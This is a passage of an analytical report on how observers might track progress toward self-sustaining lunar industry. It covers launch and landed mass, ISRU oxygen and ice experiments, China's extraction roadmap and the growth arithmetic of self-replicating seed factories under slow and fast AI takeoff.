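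Government policy may shorten the wait. In August 2026 the White House adopted a goal of 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030, compared with 176 orbital launch attempts from American soil in 2025. An earlier executive order told regulators to eliminate or speed up environmental reviews. The goal is closer than it sounds because a reusable Starship that reaches orbit and returns counts twice. If Starship ever flew 456 times from the Texas site, those flights alone would count as 912 launches and reentries. SpaceX intends to spend at least $100 billion on a second base, in Louisiana, with ten pads. Construction is due to begin in 2027, and the first launch could come in 2029.

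For resource extraction, refueling is the most important limit. A Starship reaches low orbit with too little propellant left to take a heavy cargo to the Moon, so other Starships have to bring up more and pump it across. Nobody has done this yet. Only two Starships have reached orbit, and they were never there at the same time. If each lunar cargo flight needed ten tanker flights, a number chosen only for illustration, 456 launches would produce about 41 deliveries a year. At 100 tonnes each, they would put 4,100 tonnes on the Moon, less than a tenth of the headline figure.

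Tankers will also complicate the statistics because they carry mostly propellant, and upmass will look far larger if analysts count it as part of the spacecraft. It would be better to report propellant separately. A rapid series of tanker launches would be hard to hide and would suggest that somebody was preparing to send something heavy away from Earth.

### Data centers in orbit

Few customers today need 45,600 tonnes in orbit. SpaceX hopes to create the demand itself by putting AI data centers in orbit, where solar panels can work almost continuously. It has asked American regulators to approve up to a million data-center satellites, and according to Fortune its prospectus gives 2028 as the earliest date for deploying the first ones.

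The filing sets an upper limit on the constellation's size but doesn't commit SpaceX to reaching it. If each satellite weighs one tonne and lasts five years, the full constellation would weigh a million tonnes, about 370 times the mass launched in 2025. Replacing satellites as they expire would take 200,000 tonnes a year, or 2,000 full Starship flights. This is at least consistent with the thousands of launches a year that SpaceX says it is preparing for.

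Such a boom would probably be a false alarm about lunar or asteroid mining, because launch mass could rise 70-fold while all the material still came from Earth. The owner would depend on constant deliveries from the ground, and other countries could interfere with its launches or satellites much as they could today.

It would still have some bearing on an agreement about space resources, because sunlight is one of them. A million satellites drawing 100 kilowatts each would collect 100 billion watts, about half a percent of the power humanity uses. That is too little for whoever controlled it to ignore the rest of the world. Crowding is the stronger concern. The company wants to use sun-synchronous orbits, some of which stay in nearly constant sunlight, and the best of these have limited room. A first mover that filled them would achieve a small version of what Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse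 call soft lock-out.

The boom would also leave behind rockets, pads and tankers that were built to serve data centers but could be used to launch mining machines instead. Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) reports that SpaceX's prospectus lists manufacturing and energy production on the Moon among its growth plans. The data center launches would therefore be a sign of the capacity to begin extraction, even though they wouldn't mean that extraction was starting.

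### A factory too small to notice

A more fundamental objection to watching launch mass is that a party that launches a seed factory may not need to launch much else. A 100-tonne seed factory would have made up less than 4 percent of the upmass of 2025. Quarterly upmass fell by 107 tonnes between the spring and summer of that year, and nobody considered the drop historic. An observer waiting for total upmass to surge could therefore miss the launch of a seed factory, despite its importance.

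The objection is right about the total, but its importance depends on how much of its own machinery the factory can make. If the aim is a million tonnes of lunar industry and a tenth of it has to come from Earth, Starships would have to deliver 100,000 tonnes, which takes 1,000 landings. With ten tankers for each landing, that is 11,000 launches, or 24 years at 456 launches a year. If only one percent has to come from Earth, it takes 1,100 launches, or less than two and a half years.

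Launch mass is thus a good signal only while factories still need many imported parts. Early factories probably will, because engineers have little experience of running machinery on the Moon and the first designs are likely to break, which would mean sending replacements and trying again. To succeed with a single shipment, a country would have to do most of its learning on Earth, perhaps in simulations run by very capable AI.

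### Slow and fast takeoff

This difference largely determines how to read launch figures under different assumptions about AI. In a slow takeoff, people and moderately capable machines would improve lunar industry by trial and error over a decade or more. Deliveries would grow for years before the industry could do without them, and observers could track the tonnage leaving Earth orbit each quarter. If that tonnage doubled every two or three years, as total launch mass has done recently, a signal at one-eighth of the dangerous level would give six to nine years of warning, enough for a five-year negotiation. False alarms would be the bigger problem, since satellites for internet access and data centers would make up most of the total launch mass throughout.

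In a fast takeoff, the mass launched each year would matter much less than the fleet that already existed when AI became able to design and run a seed factory. SpaceX expects its Louisiana launch site to take about two years from the start of construction to the first launch. Advanced AI might shorten this, but builders would still have to pour concrete and weld tanks. For the first year or so, the leader would mostly have to use the rockets and pads it already had.

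With a Starship flight every 33 days and ten tankers per delivery, the leader could send one cargo to the Moon in a year. With 456 launches a year, it could send one about every nine days, and the same advance in AI would leave rivals far less time to respond. Somebody who expects a fast AI takeoff should therefore watch total launch capacity, and should worry about a large fleet even if all of it is carrying internet satellites.

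Launch capacity is also very unequal. SpaceX carried 82 percent of the world's upmass in 2025, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review*, and China's main state launch company carried about 10 percent. SpaceX's share fell to 67 percent in the second quarter of 2026, but one quarter is weak evidence of a trend because a few constellations can shift the figures substantially. If the gap persists, the United States would enter a fast takeoff with most of the world's ability to put heavy machinery into space. Its government might then see less reason to bargain, although it would also control the licenses that ability depends on.

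### Mass landed on the Moon

A better measure would be the mass of working equipment landed on the Moon each year, broken down by country and company. It should exclude landing propellant and anything that takes off again, and count crashed landers as zero. It would leave out internet satellites and data centers, and it would be easy to compile because lunar landings are few and public. A similar count for asteroids could follow once anyone starts sending equipment there to stay.

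The robotic landers that reached the Moon's surface from 2020 to 2025 weighed between a few hundred kilograms and a few tonnes each, and the total landed in any one year was a few tonnes at most. In 2025 the world launched well over a thousand times as much mass into orbit as it landed there.

Because the starting point is so low, changes will be easy to see, but they may come with little warning. A single Starship that landed with 100 tonnes of cargo would deliver more than all the robotic landers of those six years combined. If that cargo were a working seed factory, one landing would take landed mass from negligible to decisive. The series therefore needs to be tracked alongside the steps that must come before such a landing: catching and reflying both stages of a V3 Starship, transferring propellant between two ships in orbit, and setting an empty ship down safely on the Moon. SpaceX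 needs the last two for NASA's Artemis program, because it intends to use V3 for the program's crewed landings. They will probably happen in public, and for reasons unrelated to mining.

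## Machines that extract and use lunar material unattended

Landed mass doesn't distinguish a working refinery on the Moon from the same weight of broken parts. The difference is whether the equipment can carry out in-situ resource utilization (ISRU), which means making useful products from the material at a landing site. The first products will probably be water and oxygen. Oxygen makes up most of the weight of rocket propellant, so making it on the Moon reduces the mass that has to be launched from Earth.

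Huxiu's *中国公布登月采矿路线图，就地取材建“太空加油站”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, cites an American estimate that a lander refilling with lunar oxygen could carry about 550 tonnes instead of 100, at a fifth of the cost per tonne. If that is roughly right, using lunar oxygen would make launch statistics harder to interpret, because the same mass launched from Earth would put several times as much machinery on the Moon.

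### A ladder of demonstrations

News reports of "mining the Moon" can refer to any of six achievements.

| Step | What counts as reaching it |
|---|---|
| Finding | Instruments measure how much of a resource a site holds, how deep it lies and in what form |
| Extraction | A machine gets the raw material out of the ground |
| Processing | A machine turns it into a measured amount of product, such as oxygen |
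| Use | Somebody breathes the product, burns it in an engine or builds with it |
| Endurance | The plant runs for months without human direction |
| Profit | The product costs less than the same thing brought from Earth |

The steps need not come in this order, and where a demonstration takes place matters as much as which step it demonstrates. Making oxygen from lunar soil on the Moon, where no technician can clear a blocked pipe, would be much stronger evidence than making it from imitation lunar soil in a Florida vacuum chamber.

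"Unattended" can mean that a plant has nobody on site but is controlled from Earth, or that nobody directs it at all. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, so a lunar mine could operate for years, and even make a profit, under remote control. But an industry that doubles every few months cannot double its trained staff at the same rate. The idea that a first mover could outgrow everyone else therefore depends most on endurance, which can be measured simply as the longest time a plant has run between human commands.

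The profitability of ISRU depends on the price of transport. China.com's *中国月球采矿计划曝光，2030年前，先攻克月球制氧难题* (2026) puts the cost of delivering a kilogram of water to the Moon at about $35,000. At that price, a machine that makes 100 kilograms a year replaces deliveries worth $3.5 million a year. Lower launch prices would make the machine cheaper to deliver but reduce the value of its water, so they could bring more equipment to the Moon while delaying the point at which ISRU pays for itself.

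### Water from icy soil

The Moon's axis barely tilts, so the floors of some craters near its poles never get sunlight and can hold ice for billions of years. In 2009 NASA crashed a probe called LCROSS into one of them, Cabeus. Scientists estimated from the plume that the material there was about 5.6 percent water by weight, plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. According to Huxiu's *月球“水厂”离我们还有多远？* (2026), a review of lunar water research first published by the Shanghai Astronomy Museum, this figure is for one spot and is not an average. Instruments in orbit have detected clear signs of surface ice in only about 3.5 percent of the areas cold enough to keep it.

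A machine collects the water by warming the soil, for example with microwaves. In a vacuum the ice turns straight into vapor, which seeps out between the grains and freezes on a cold plate. The machine then melts this ice and purifies and stores the water.

Most of the difficulty is in catching the vapor. In a 2023 experiment on artificial icy soil, 25 minutes of microwaves drove off up to 67 percent of the water, but the researchers did not collect any. In a later test with a cold trap, they caught about 44 percent on average. In a 2026 computer simulation, only 21.4 percent of the vapor escaped from the ground, and the rest refroze in colder soil nearby.

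These percentages determine how much soil a plant has to dig. A tonne of soil like that at Cabeus holds 56 kilograms of water, and a machine that caught 44 percent of it would get about 25 kilograms. To produce 1,000 tonnes of water, the machine would have to process roughly 41,000 tonnes of soil. If it caught only 21.4 percent, it would need about 83,000 tonnes.

Power is the other difficulty, since solar panels are useless in permanent shadow. Zhao (2026) reports in *迈向驻月梦想*, an article for a Chinese regional newspaper, that a team at the Harbin Institute of Technology proposes to put lasers on sunlit ridges and beam energy down to the machines. Dust near the ground can weaken such a beam by more than 20 decibels per kilometer, leaving less than a hundredth of its power after one kilometer, so the team would mount the receivers at least two meters up. The system is still a design study,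 and the team has yet to test it under simulated lunar conditions.

### Oxygen from rock

Oxygen makes up about 40 percent of the weight of ordinary lunar soil, or regolith, but it is bound in compounds such as silica and iron oxide. *Zapping Moon Dirt With Electricity Could Keep Future Astronauts Breathing* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes one way to free it, called molten regolith electrolysis. A reactor melts the soil and passes a current through it. The negatively charged oxygen moves to the positive electrode and bubbles out, while metals collect at the bottom. The method works anywhere on the Moon and needs no ice.

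*Large-Scale Demonstration of Molten Regolith Electrolysis for Oxygen Production* describes a test that NASA and Lunar Resources, a Houston company, ran in late 2024. They put 25 kilograms of imitation lunar soil into the company's LR-1 reactor, inside a vacuum chamber, and heated it to about 1,400°C over two days. Then they applied 210 amps at 45 volts, which raised the temperature above 1,700°C. In nine hours the reactor produced 575 grams of oxygen. That is an average of 64 grams an hour (NASA's rounded figure is 70), nearly enough for two astronauts to breathe. NASA called this extraction "at a commercial scale," which seems generous because the reactor released only about 6 percent of the oxygen in the soil.

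The figures also allow a rough estimate of the power a larger plant would need. Releasing one molecule of oxygen takes four electrons, so 210 amps can produce at most about 63 grams an hour. Allowing for rounding, nearly all of the current seems to have gone into making oxygen, so a higher output would require a proportionally larger current. The reactor drew 210 × 45 watts, or about 9.5 kilowatts, which is roughly 148 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of oxygen, not counting the external heaters. At that rate, making 1,000 tonnes a year would take a steady 17 megawatts, more than a hundred times what the International Space Station uses. A bigger reactor should waste less heat and so use less energy per kilogram. Still, anyone making oxygen on this scale would first have to land a large power plant, which other countries would probably notice.

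China's Deep Space Exploration Laboratory uses molten-salt electrolysis, in which lunar soil is placed in a bath of melted salt and releases its oxygen at a lower temperature. European researchers also favor this process. Redlich, Pal and colleagues have studied the design of ROXY, a lunar pilot plant that combines it with ceramic membranes. A group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) presented its own work on the process at TUM's *Space Resources Roundtable 2026*.

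Other reactors use a chemical reaction instead of an electric current. Hot hydrogen can pull oxygen out of ilmenite, an iron-titanium mineral, to form water vapor. In a 2021 experiment with Apollo samples, this yielded about 10.6 kilograms of water per tonne of soil from the Moon's dark plains but only 2 from its highlands, the type of terrain found around the south pole. In 2024, a Chinese team reported 51 to 76 kilograms per tonne from Chang'e-5 soil, using hydrogen the soil already contained. But the team calculated that yield from the amount of iron formed and did not collect the water, so the result is evidence about the reaction but does not yet show how much water a plant could recover.

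Engineers often grade such hardware by technology readiness level, a scale from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for equipment proven in use. NASA aimed to raise molten regolith electrolysis from level 3 to level 4 with the LR-1 work. Haggerty, of the American company Sierra Space, reports level 6 for key parts of a reactor that uses carbon to strip oxygen from regolith, after tests in a chamber that simulated lunar vacuum and temperatures. NASA has since combined that reactor with mirrors that heat it with sunlight (NASA, 2026). Level 6 is a good grade, but it doesn't measure how long the machine can run without help.

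### What machines have done away from Earth

MOXIE, an instrument about the size of a microwave oven on NASA's Perseverance rover, was the first device to make a useful product from local material on another world. Between 2021 and 2023, it split carbon dioxide from the Martian air into oxygen and carbon monoxide. It made 122 grams of oxygen in 16 runs, at up to 12 grams an hour, and then released the gas.

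MOXIE therefore reached the processing step on another planet, but it skipped digging, the hardest part of lunar ISRU, because it took in air. It also showed little endurance, since its runs lasted about an hour and were weeks or months apart. Controllers on Earth planned each run.

Tests on the Moon have so far gone less well. NASA's PRIME-1 experiment, a one-meter drill with an instrument to identify gases in the soil it was meant to bring up, flew on Intuitive Machines' IM-2 lander in March 2025. The lander tipped over on arrival and operated for less than a day. Engineers could move the drill through its full range, but it never reached the soil, so the experiment tested a drill in space without reaching even the finding step.

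The longest of these oxygen runs on Earth was the nine-hour run in Florida, during which people adjusted the heaters. A six-month run would be almost 500 times as long. Lunar soil is sharp, clings to surfaces and carries an electric charge, so it wears down seals and clogs gaps. A reactor also has to survive contact with molten rock. According to Huxiu's review of water extraction, nobody has run the whole sequence from digging to storage on the Moon by any method.

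Stored oxygen has to stay cold because liquid propellants boil away if they warm up. Hall (2026) lists this among the problems in *Liquid Oxygen Flight Demonstration*, which describes a NASA test satellite. Like Starship refueling, the satellite can help with the use step without any connection to mining.

### The missions that come next

China's Chang'e-7, which consists of an orbiter, a lander, a rover and a small hopping probe, was supposed to make the next big advance in finding ice. Asa Stahl of the Planetary Society explained in ABC News' *China's bid for lunar water launches Sunday* (2026) that the hopper would fly into a permanently shadowed crater, walk a short distance, drill a sample and fly back into sunlight, perhaps several times. The signal delay of more than two seconds is too long for anyone to steer a landing from Earth, so the hopper would have to fly autonomously, but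 it would not run any industrial process by itself.

Chinese officials called off the launch in late August 2026, hours before liftoff. They first linked the delay to a typhoon, then postponed the mission until at least 2027 without giving a reason. *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (Foust, 2026) mentions suggestions that lighting at the landing site left only a short launch window. *China Presses Forward on Human Moon Landing Before 2030* (David, 2026) still includes the mission among the program's planned flights.

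American landers are late too. At the start of 2026, NASA expected up to four commercial landers to fly that year, but none had flown by late October.

| Mission | What it could add | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Griffin-1 (Voyager, formerly Astrobotic) | Experience with landing cargo | Late 2026, or January 2027 at the earliest on NASA's schedule |
| Blue Moon Mark 1 (Blue Origin) | Experience with landing cargo | Early 2027 |
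| Blue Ghost 2 (Firefly) and IM-3 (Intuitive Machines) | Experience with landing cargo | 2027 |
| Chang'e-7 (China) | Finding ice near the south pole | 2027 at the earliest |
| Chang'e-8 (China) | Extraction and processing on the Moon | About 2029 |

Griffin-1 is the furthest along of the four American landers, having passed a series of tests at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to NASA (2026). None of the four carries an extraction plant, but they matter because a later lander will have to, and because only one of the four earlier missions in the same NASA program fully succeeded. A demonstration needs a working lander as well as a successful launch. If half of all landers failed and a replacement took two years, demonstrations would run an average of two years late.

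Spaceflight Now's *Preview* (2026) describes NASA's larger plan to build a base near the Moon's south pole in three stages, the first mainly involving more frequent crew and cargo flights. In March 2026 the agency spoke of nine robotic landings in 2027 and ten in 2028. By October, an official described 2027 as a year to "ramp up." Companies are also developing extraction equipment. Blue Origin has a reactor called Air Pioneer that passes a current through regolith to release oxygen, according to Sky at Night Magazine's *US space firm Blue Origin just extracted oxygen from Moon dust*.

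### The Chinese roadmap

China has put dates on most stages of lunar resource development. Wu Weiren, chief designer of its lunar exploration program, and his team published a paper on developing resources beyond Earth in the *Journal of Deep Space Exploration* on October 30, 2026. According to Huxiu's summary, China would verify at least one key extraction technology on the Moon by 2030, either for oxygen from regolith or for water from icy soil. From 2030 to 2040, it would build a small production line near its lunar research station and test whether water extraction, oxygen production and metal smelting are practical there. Large-scale use would follow after 2040. China.com's account places the small demonstration system around 2040 and large-scale capability around 2050, so these dates seem to mark the end of each stage.

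The first date depends heavily on Chang'e-8, which is due to carry an ISRU experiment. If that mission slipped by two years or crashed, China would probably miss 2030 unless its first crewed landing could carry out such an experiment instead.

The paper also reports tests on Earth. The Deep Space Exploration Laboratory collected water from icy soil in a cold vacuum at 34.75 grams an hour. Its molten-salt reactor averaged 11.04 grams of oxygen an hour, with a peak of 14.49, in a continuous run of an hour and a half. The run produced only about 17 grams in total and was too short to show more than a little about the reactor's endurance.

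Chinese planners want autonomy. In Global Times' *Chinese academicians and experts unveil cutting-edge technologies for lunar research station construction* (2025), Chen Jie of the Chinese Academy of Engineering named fully autonomous operation as one of the lunar station's three pillars. Science and Technology Daily's *Project to Boost Space Resource Development* (2026) lists "intelligent autonomous mining" as a priority of Tiangong Kaiwu, a state project for 2026 to 2030. Both articles describe intentions, and only a published test would be evidence that such machines work.

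Chinese specialists broadly share the roadmap's timing. In *地外原位资源利用任务需求与关键技术调查研究*, a survey of the field that draws on expert assessments, Zhou and colleagues (2025) expect most of China's ISRU technologies to arrive between 2031 and 2036. They name missing infrastructure, including test facilities, as one of the main constraints.

### From grams to a thousand tonnes

A plant that made 11.04 grams of oxygen an hour all year would produce about 97 kilograms. A goal of 1,000 tonnes a year, roughly what the upper stage of one Starship holds when full, would require about 10,300 times as much, or 13.3 doublings.

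| Ground test | Oxygen if it ran all year | Doublings to 1,000 tonnes a year | Time if output doubles yearly | Time if output doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese molten-salt test | 97 kg | 13.3 | 13.3 years | 3.3 years |
| Chinese ice test (oxygen in the water) | 271 kg | 11.9 | 11.9 years | 3.0 years |
| NASA and Lunar Resources | 560 kg | 10.8 | 10.8 years | 2.7 years |

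NASA's reactor made nearly six times as much oxygen per hour as the Chinese one, but this is a lead of only two and a half doublings, so small differences between laboratory records are not very informative.

If China started at 11 grams an hour on the Moon in 2030 and reached 1,000 tonnes a year in 2050, output would double about every 18 months. It would reach that rate in 2043 if it doubled every year, or in the spring of 2033 if it doubled every three months.

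Early industry may not grow by steady doublings. An agency that is happy with a small reactor can make the next one a hundred times bigger, which is more than six doublings in one step. A reactor that runs well for an hour may also lead to nothing for a decade because its electrodes corrode. The calculation gives a sense of scale and is not a forecast. Even 1,000 tonnes a year, enough to refill one Starship, would not close the window, because the country producing it would still rely on Earth for almost all of its machinery.

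### Whether a delay buys time

A one-year delay to a mission like Chang'e-7 gives negotiators an extra year only if it also delays whatever would eventually close the window. Suppose that an extraction test was due in 2029 and the window would close in 2035, giving six years' warning. If both dates slip by two years, the warning is still six years. If the test slips to 2031 but the window still closes in 2035, because the closing date depends on progress in AI and robotics on Earth, the warning falls to four years, less than the five that a negotiation might take.

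The cause of a delay helps indicate which case applies. Blue Moon Mark 1 is delayed by an explosion at the launch pad of Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket. Losing the pad holds up every heavy cargo that would have used it, which probably slows industry a little. By contrast, a bad lighting season at one landing site does not slow work on reactors.

How much a missing result matters also depends on whether later work needs it. Engineers planning to mine ice need to know how much there is, how deep it lies and what form it takes. *China Moon mission to find water ice* (de Grijs, 2026) lists all three as unknown, so losing Chang'e-7's data for a year or more is a real setback for these engineers. Companies that get oxygen from ordinary regolith can carry on without the data.

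The Chang'e-7 delay may also have helped negotiators by prolonging the time in which no government knows how common lunar ice is. Stahl points out that if ice is common, there will be plenty of good sites, whereas if it is rare, it could matter who arrives first. Governments are behind a small veil of ignorance, and might agree more easily on a rule for sharing ice before a probe finds the most valuable crater. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the United States "may have dodged a bullet," since a landing might have kept others away from the best spots, which suggests that at least one side already sees this as a race.

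### Reading the ladder in a slow and a fast takeoff

In a slow takeoff the ladder would work quite well. The steps would probably come years apart, on missions that governments announce long in advance, and each failure would leave time for another attempt. If output doubled yearly, a five-year negotiation that began with the first successful extraction on the Moon would end about eight years before output reached 1,000 tonnes. The main danger would be complacency, because after enough missed launch dates officials might stop taking any date seriously, even a correct one.

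With three-month doublings, the same negotiation would end 20 months too late. To finish in time, it would have to begin based on tests on Earth, ideally of a plant that digs and processes material and repairs itself in a vacuum chamber for months without human intervention. Very capable AI could shorten the design work and much of the testing, but not a six-month endurance run. A government in a hurry could skip that run by landing several copies of a plant and accepting that some would fail.

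Everyone can see a mission launch, but tests on Earth are harder to follow because they take place in indoor vacuum chambers, and the chambers' owners decide what to publish. Even NASA, which had no reason for secrecy and announced the Florida test itself, presented the detailed results only in July 2026, some 20 months after the experiment. If output had doubled every three months, it would have grown about a hundredfold in that time.

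## Factories that build more factories

Even if a plant on the Moon makes a thousand tonnes of oxygen a year, a second plant would have to come from Earth. A space industry can grow beyond what shipments from Earth can support only if it makes its own machines, including excavators, furnaces, robots and the tools that make them. A working seed factory, meaning one that can make these machines, would be the clearest sign that its owner might soon stop needing anyone else. Nobody has built one, but laboratories have demonstrated some of its parts.

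### Self-replication as a matter of degree

Whether a machine can copy itself depends on how much help it gets. In 1980 a NASA summer study, Advanced Automation for Space Missions, examined self-copying factories for the Moon. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), written by participants in the study, describes a row of industrial robots, each complete except for one fuse. The first robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbor, which starts up and can do the same. The robots reproduce in a sense, but their builders did nearly all the work. A machine that could assemble its copy from loose atoms would be at the other extreme. A lunar factory that started from raw soil and received some parts from Earth would fall in between.

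Closure is the share of a factory's own mass that it can make from local material. If closure is c, the factory has to import the remaining 1 − c, so each tonne of imports supports

1 ÷ (1 − c) tonnes of factory.

| Closure | Factory supported by one imported tonne | Imports needed for a billion tonnes of industry | Growth per year on 4,100 tonnes of imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 10 tonnes | 100 million tonnes | 41,000 tonnes |
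| 96 percent | 25 tonnes | 40 million tonnes | about 103,000 tonnes |
| 99 percent | 100 tonnes | 10 million tonnes | 410,000 tonnes |

The last column assumes that 4,100 tonnes of cargo reach the Moon each year, which is what 456 Starship launches could deliver if each cargo flight needed ten tankers. A factory at 99 percent closure might double every year while it was small. Once it needed more than 4,100 tonnes of parts from Earth a year, it could add only 410,000 tonnes annually, and reaching a billion tonnes would take about 2,400 years. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, found the same problem in a model of lunar industry: if every computer chip had to come from Earth, within a few decades the chips alone would become too expensive to launch.

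The NASA participants also distinguished closure of matter from closure of energy and information. A factory has energy closure if it can power its own construction, and information closure if it can direct the work without outside help. Information is the easiest of the three to import. A radio signal weighs nothing, so launch records would not show how much a remotely controlled factory depended on instructions from outside.

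Earth's industry already has full closure, since its machines and workers together make every machine it contains. AI could remove the need for workers on Earth without changing how many parts a lunar factory has to import, so observers should track human labor and imported parts separately.

### The last parts to come from Earth

Early studies of space manufacturing concluded that 90 to 96 percent closure was attainable for particular products. None of those products was a copy of the factory, so the figures are at best an optimistic guide to self-replication. Engineers call the remaining 4 to 10 percent "vitamin parts" because a factory needs them in small amounts and cannot easily make them. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* gives microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples.

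Chips are the hardest part for a self-replicating factory to make. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, counts around 30 physical and chemical processes in a modern chip plant, which also needs a large stock of chemicals. Ellery considers such a plant totally infeasible as part of a self-replicating system. In a Space.com interview, *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, Ellery called making solid-state electronics on the Moon "virtually impossible."

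Bearings and precision tools are difficult for a different reason. The balls in a good bearing must be round to within about a thousandth of a millimeter, and making them takes accurate grinding machines and even more accurate gauges. A factory that copied its tools without reliable gauges would pass their errors on to the next set, which would add errors of its own.

Making a missing part in the factory can also add new parts to the list. A factory that cannot make bearings needs a bearing grinder, and the grinder has parts of its own. If each part on the list adds r new parts on average, the final list is 1/(1 − r) times as long as the original. It doubles when r is 0.5 and grows tenfold when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, it never ends. The NASA participants argued that the list must be finite, since a finite set of machines makes all the goods manufactured on Earth, but they did not know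 how small a self-sufficient set could be.

Scarce elements cause a similar problem. The tonnes of soil needed per tonne of machinery equal the element's share of the machine divided by the product of its share of the soil and the fraction recovered. If a metal makes up 0.1 percent of a machine, lunar soil contains 10 grams of it per tonne, and the process recovers half, each tonne of machinery requires 200 tonnes of soil, even if every other element is plentiful. Designers can avoid this by substituting a more common metal, usually with some loss of performance.

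Closure by mass can therefore be misleading. In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, points out that a factory could make 99 percent of its mass locally and still depend completely on imported electronics, seals or catalysts for the last 1 percent. Turyshev recommends measuring coverage separately for each essential type of product, along with how long the site could run without deliveries.

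The second measure is probably more important for bargaining. Light parts are easy to stockpile. A factory that uses 10 tonnes of imported chips a year and has 50 tonnes in store could last five years without a delivery if it stayed the same size. If it doubled in size every year, it would need 20 tonnes in the second year and 40 in the third, and the store would run out after two and a half years. Other countries might be able to stop such a factory from growing long after they could no longer shut it down.

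### Four designs for a seed factory

The designs differ most in how they handle the vitamin parts.

| Design | Seed mass | Closure | Doubling time | From 100 tonnes to a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA summer study | 100 tonnes | 90–96 percent, from studies of other products | 2 years | 47 years |
| Space Studies Institute | 37 tonnes | Main machines only | 90 days | 6 years |
| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tonnes at first, 12 to 41 in all | Rises to 100 percent | About 7.5 months once mature | 15 years |
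| Ellery | 1 tonne, as a costing example | Close to 100 percent | Under 4 months | 7 years |

NASA's interest began with a group that met in 1979 to consider what very advanced automation could do in space. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the group asked how long 100 tonnes of machinery on the Moon would need to make a million tonnes of solar cells. It would take 6,000 years if the machinery made only solar cells, but less than 20 if it first made more machinery.

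The summer study then sketched the factory. Robots would pave a disk 120 meters across with melted lunar soil and set up chemical plants, casting and cutting machines and assembly robots under a roof of solar panels. The participants' estimates of the mass of a seed factory that could make 100 tonnes of its own components a year ranged from 63 to 146 tonnes, so the design was plausible but inexact. They assumed that the factory would copy itself in one working year. In their growth table, that is a doubling time of two calendar years, not one, presumably because solar power fails during the two-week lunar night.

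The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) gives a much faster figure, 90 days, but for copying less equipment. A six-tonne chemical plant would supply a machine shop, which would copy itself, the chemical plant and a launching device in that time. Over the same 90 days, the chemical plant would produce oxygen and 23 tonnes of aluminum, iron and silicon. The whole installation would weigh 37 tonnes, so 90 days cannot be the time needed to double everything on the site.

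In a study first published in 2013, Metzger and colleagues proposed starting with equipment too simple to copy itself. Earth would send the Moon 7.7 tonnes of excavators, chemical plants, 3D printers and robots under remote control. These would use poor local alloys to build a second generation, which would be less efficient and two and a half times as heavy as the first. Later generations would improve, much as industry on Earth did after the 1700s. The share of electronics made on the Moon would rise from 90 percent for the third generation to 95 for the fourth, 99 for the fifth and 100 for the sixth.

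In the slower version of the model, 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years grow into 156 tonnes of equipment. In the faster version, 41 tonnes grow into 40,000. Each landed tonne supports 13 tonnes in the slower version and nearly 1,000 in the faster one, equivalent to overall closure of about 92 and 99.9 percent. A follow-up, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), suggests that a staged start could cut launch mass more than tenfold compared with sending a complete factory. Metzger and colleagues also warned that the first nation to control such an industry would have a "perpetual lead" over any that started later. That follows only if the later nation's industry grows no faster than the first's and the later nation cannot copy the first's machines.

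Ellery tries to eliminate the vitamin parts by using simpler technology. The design relies on a short list of lunar materials, with electric motors for everything that moves and vacuum tubes instead of chips. It is an industrial ecology, which *Sustainable ISRU on the Moon* defines as a set of processes in which one's waste is another's input. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) suggests that simple nuclear reactors could also be made from lunar resources, which would help during the long lunar night.

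The weakness of this approach is computing. Vacuum tubes are far too bulky and use far too much power to run an AI that could manage an unattended factory. The controlling software could run in data centers on Earth, but the factory would then depend on Earth for information instead of chips.

The growth rate in Ellery's *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* (2017) is also an assumption. The paper projects about a million units within six years of the first, which requires each machine to make two copies every six months. No one has measured how long even one copy would take.

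### A check on the doubling time

Turyshev's paper, dated October 2026, includes a benchmark that is easier to test: a set of lunar machines weighing 7.7 tonnes and drawing 64 kilowatts would make 24.5 tonnes of parts a year. These are the first-generation machines from the study by Metzger and colleagues, so the benchmark is not independent evidence that such a set would work. It does show how much the output depends on a few assumptions.

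The set has eight 3D printers, each producing half a kilogram an hour. If sunlight powers them 70 percent of the time, they produce 24.5 tonnes a year. At a tenth of a kilogram an hour, close to what commercial printers managed when Metzger and colleagues wrote, output falls to 4.9 tonnes. If sunlight also powers them only 40 percent of the time and inspectors reject a fifth of the parts, output falls further, to 2.2 tonnes.

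The second generation is two and a half times as heavy, so replacing the whole set takes about 19 tonnes of parts. Making them would take a little over nine months at the highest output, about four years with slow printers, and more than eight years in the worst case. Metzger and colleagues likewise found that slow printing could stretch a generation to ten years. They expected casting to be much faster than printing for parts needed in large numbers, which seems right because few factories on Earth make gears by printing.

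Wear makes slow copying worse. Turyshev gives a growth condition that amounts to

growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per tonne of plant − share of plant worn out each year.

If a plant makes its own mass every year, uses all of that output to expand and loses 10 percent of its mass a year to wear, it grows at 90 percent a year and doubles in about nine months. If its owner takes half the output as oxygen or satellites, growth drops to 40 percent and doubling takes 21 months. A plant that needs four years to replace its own mass, and whose machines last four years, never grows. Growth therefore depends as much on how long the equipment lasts as on how fast the printers work.

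By this benchmark, monthly doubling would require making 7.7 tonnes in a month, or 10.5 kilograms an hour, day and night. That is nearly four times the optimistic average for this set and about 19 times the average with slow printers, even if the copies are no heavier than the originals. Physics does not rule this out, but it would take machinery quite unlike what Metzger and colleagues had in mind.

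### From 100 tonnes to a billion

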